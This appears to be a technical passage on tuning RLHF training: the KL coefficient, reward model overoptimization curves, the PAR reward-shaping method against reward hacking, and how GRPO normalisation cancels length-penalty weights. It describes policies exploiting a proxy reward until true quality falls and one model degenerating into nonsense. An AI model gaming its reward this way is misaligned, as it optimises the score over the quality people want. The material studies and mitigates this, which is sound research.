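The effect of the KL coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Suppose the starting model gives a polite answer 10% of the time and a blunt one 90%, and the reward model scores the polite answer one point higher. The policy with the highest KL-penalized reward multiplies the starting odds of a polite answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so it is polite 23% of the time at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.2. If a new reward model gives scores twice as far apart, β has to double to keep the same behaviour, as SAC's temperature does when rewards double.

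### The true score rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far training can push a reward model's score before the answers get worse, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model on a proxy's score and recorded the gold score as well.

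The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed the curve

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. With the made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at a divergence of 20, and by 148 the gold score is back where it started. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which makes the peak higher and later. If $b$ falls to 0.3 in the example, the peak moves to a divergence of 106. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models hardly did better than chance.

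In the traffic simulator, larger networks exploited the reward in ways that smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues found no such effect in language models, but they compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably change the gold score. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping early would have. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the other hyperparameters, most of which they left at PPO's defaults.

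If the result holds, tuning β amounts to choosing when to stop training. A search that ranked models by the gold score could find the peak, but one that ranked them by the proxy score would tend to drop the penalty, as in the traffic simulator.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted, with GPT-4's judgements as the true score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but it did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same rise and fall, and points out that earlier studies mostly took the reward model as given and did not examine how much divergence its preference data could support.

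### A ceiling on the score

Another way to limit the damage is to change the shape of the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score with that of a reference answer, which the starting model writes for the same prompt:

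$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R - R_{\text{ref}})}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the shaped reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Training starts with the difference between their scores near zero, where the curve is steepest.

The curve also changes what the KL penalty does. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005 in their main experiments. The last column shows how large an increase in the logarithm, the cost of moving away from the starting model, one more point of score can pay for:

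| Score above the reference | Shaped reward | Gain from one more point | Increase it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.231 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.072 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 0.8 |

Without shaping, one more point from the reward model always adds 1 to the reward, which can offset the penalty for an increase of 200 in the KL divergence. Shaping therefore acts like raising β as the model improves.

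This shaping is not potential-based, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose one model gives two answers that score 6 above the reference and 2 below it, while a second model gives two answers that each score 1 above it. Before shaping, the first model has the higher average, 2 against 1. After shaping, the averages are 0.56 and 0.73, so the second model has the higher one.

Fu and colleagues give two reasons why a ceiling on the reward should help. First, high scores are the least trustworthy. Once the reward model's preference for an answer passed about 0.8, it stopped matching the verdicts of an independent judge. Second, very large rewards destabilise PPO's value network, which predicts future rewards, and the network's errors then lead to overly large changes in the policy. In their runs, these errors were smaller and steadier with the shaped reward.

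They tested PAR against seven alternatives by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results. These are the scores after one pass through the data. The win rate is against the starting model and adjusts for length, and the MT-Bench score is out of 10:

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
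| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log of the sigmoid, with a higher reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Several reward models averaged into one | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest score so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The model trained on unshaped scores had stopped giving usable answers. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one such model produced a nonsensical string of technical and celestial words. Clipping also limits the reward at any given moment, but the limits rise with the running average, which may be why clipping didn't help.

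The gap between the unshaped score and PAR also depends a good deal on the KL coefficient, β. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 with no shaping. The reward-model score went down and the win rate went up, and a simple cap on the reward had a similar effect. An unshaped reward with a well-chosen β would therefore probably have done much better than 0.1%. A fair test of the shaping would tune β separately for each method, as joint searches do for simulated robots.

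PAR's benefits also varied with the model and the algorithm. On a second dataset, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero when PPO used unshaped scores, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. With GRPO, which has no value network, Qwen3-4B's final win rate was slightly higher without shaping (0.84 against 0.81). Llama3.1-8B with GRPO ended at 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 without, but a method that learns directly from the comparisons reached 0.74.

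Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best snapshot from a training run. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, which leaves more room for error in choosing when to stop. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers. They preferred the PAR-trained model's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

### A length weight that cancels out

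Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is now common in training on checked answers. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage $\hat A$ by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. PPO usually normalizes advantages in a similar way, but over a whole batch. Normalizing separately for each prompt can leave a reward weight with no effect.

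Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, all of them correct. Each earns $1 - w\ell$, where $w$ is the weight of a length penalty and ℓ is the relative length. The lengths are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the average reward is $1 - w/2$ and the standard deviation is $0.373\,w$. For the shortest answer,

$$\hat A = \frac{1 - (1 - w/2)}{0.373\,w} = \frac{0.5\,w}{0.373\,w} \approx 1.34$$

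The weight cancels, and it does so for the other three answers too:

| Relative length | Reward, w = 0.5 | Reward, w = 0.01 | Advantage, either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.34 |
| 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.997 | 0.45 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.993 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.990 | −1.34 |

Cutting the penalty to a fiftieth of its size changes nothing in this group. GRPO pushes the model away from the longest answer as hard as before, even though that answer is correct.

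The weight matters when some answers are wrong. In a group with three correct answers of relative lengths 0, 1/2 and 1, and one wrong answer with a reward of 0, the gap in advantage between the shortest and longest correct answers is 1.35 at w = 0.5, 0.24 at w = 0.1 and 0.02 at w = 0.01. In the group with four correct answers, the gap is always 2.68. The strength of the length penalty therefore depends on how often the model gets every answer in a group right, and it grows as training succeeds. It also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the fixed-size advantages in an all-correct group move the model.

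Arora and Zanette (2025) made the same calculation for evenly spread lengths in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. They then saw the effect in training with normalisation, as answers shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

β behaves differently under GRPO as well. According to *Echo Chamber* (2025), the training library OpenRLHF puts the KL penalty inside the reward for PPO but adds it separately to the training objective for GRPO. Doubling every score weakens the penalty in the first arrangement. In the second, normalisation removes the doubling and the penalty keeps its strength. A value of β that works with one algorithm is thus a poor guide to the other.

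### Restoring the weight

The simplest repair is to subtract the average reward of the other answers without dividing by the standard deviation, as Arora and Zanette do. In the example, the shortest answer's advantage becomes two thirds of $w$, or 0.067 at w = 0.1, so it is again proportional to the weight. With a weight of 0.1, their 7-billion-parameter model used about 30% fewer tokens on a standard set of mathematics problems and lost one percentage point of accuracy. Larger weights shortened the answers further and reduced accuracy more.

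This repair can fail when there are several rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. When trained with GRPO, the model produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division by the standard deviation, it never learned the format.

Another option is to leave out the groups that cause the problem. *APR* (2026), which penalises redundant reasoning, uses the DAPO algorithm's sampling rule to update the model only on groups with both right and wrong answers. But easy prompts, where the model could most safely be brief, then no longer contribute to training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) keeps these prompts and calibrates the penalty coefficient, with the aim that a correct answer of average length keeps an advantage of at least zero. Longer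 correct answers can still have a negative advantage, for example when 15 of 16 answers are correct.

A designer can also penalise only overlong answers. In a second task, Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with a length reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens and 0 for going over. All answers within the limit get the same length reward, so a group of correct answers that stay within it has no reward differences to magnify. If one of four correct answers runs over, the weight still cancels, so that answer gets an advantage of −1.73 at any weight.

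Their own method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards:

$$A = w_1 \hat A_1 + w_2 \hat A_2 + \dots$$

In the group of four correct answers, correctness contributes nothing to the advantages, and the length advantages are ±1.34 and ±0.45 times $w$. At $w = 0.1$, the shortest answer gets an advantage of 0.134. A last step rescales the advantages across the batch, which keeps their proportions between prompts.

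Even so, the weight had less effect than expected. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, with either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Since GDPO doesn't cancel the weight, normalisation can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues point to unequal difficulty, since staying short is much easier than being right. When they trained a smaller model, it reached a nearly full length score within about 100 steps.

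Changing the form of the reward worked better than changing its weight. In a further version, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the AIME results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
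| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the number of overlong answers, which made the weight tunable. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three points there could easily be due to chance, but the large differences in length are more reliable.

### Automatic tuning when each run takes hours

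Published searches in this area mostly cover β, the learning rate and other algorithm settings. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest example. It used Bayesian optimisation to tune six settings of GRPO: the learning rate and its schedule, the clipping range, the limit on gradient size, β, and the number of answers per prompt. The search ranked configurations by accuracy on questions with checkable answers.

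One complete trial with a 7-billion-parameter model took 8.8 hours on two GPUs, so five trials fit into the search's 48-hour budget. A hundred trials, roughly the number used for the simulated walkers, would take 37 days. Chen and colleagues therefore ran most trials on a model of the same family with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, which cut the average trial time to 35 minutes. They also stopped a trial if the KL divergence grew too fast or the reward kept falling.

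Averaged over four tests, the tuned settings compared with a published recipe as follows:

| Model | Recipe | Random search | Bayesian search with a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 58.6% | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 81.2% | – | 82.9% |

The large gain for Llama may mean that the recipe suited it badly.

Searching on a small model works only if the same settings suit the large one. In a check with five configurations, nine of the ten pairs ranked in the same order on both models. But the learning rate, which had the most influence on accuracy, transferred less well than settings with little influence. Rates above 0.000005 could look good on the small model and make the large one overfit.

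β made little difference in these experiments. The search allowed values only between 0.0005 and 0.005, and a program checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model whose errors the training could exploit. Over a wider range, β did matter for *Pangu Embedded* (2025), a reasoning model whose developers ran a grid search over β, batch size and sampling temperature. A very large β kept the model close to where it had started. With no penalty at all, accuracy sometimes rose quickly and then dropped. They settled on 0.01.

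Other projects tune less. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the researchers chose the learning rate first and β second, the same kind of sequence Google used for its office robots. They raised the learning rate until training began to collapse at the default β, then adjusted β until training was stable again, so their β was tuned for that learning rate. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports a minimal search, with β chosen because the score from a gold reward model was improving. In *AutoLLMResearch* (2026), a language model proposes configurations to maximize the validation score. One of its tasks has three learning rates, three batch sizes and two values of β, or 18 combinations.

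None of these searches includes the weight of a length or format term. The closest is the Gaussian-process search over how much reward each token receives. Little published work therefore shows whether tuning β, the other reward weights and the learning rate together would beat tuning them in turn. Obstacles include the cost of a run and the choice of task metric. A search that ranked models by accuracy alone would reject a length penalty that lowered accuracy even slightly. It could also miss faults in the writing. For example, Pangu Embedded's answers became hard to read and mixed languages at a high sampling temperature, which a check of the final answer alone would not detect.
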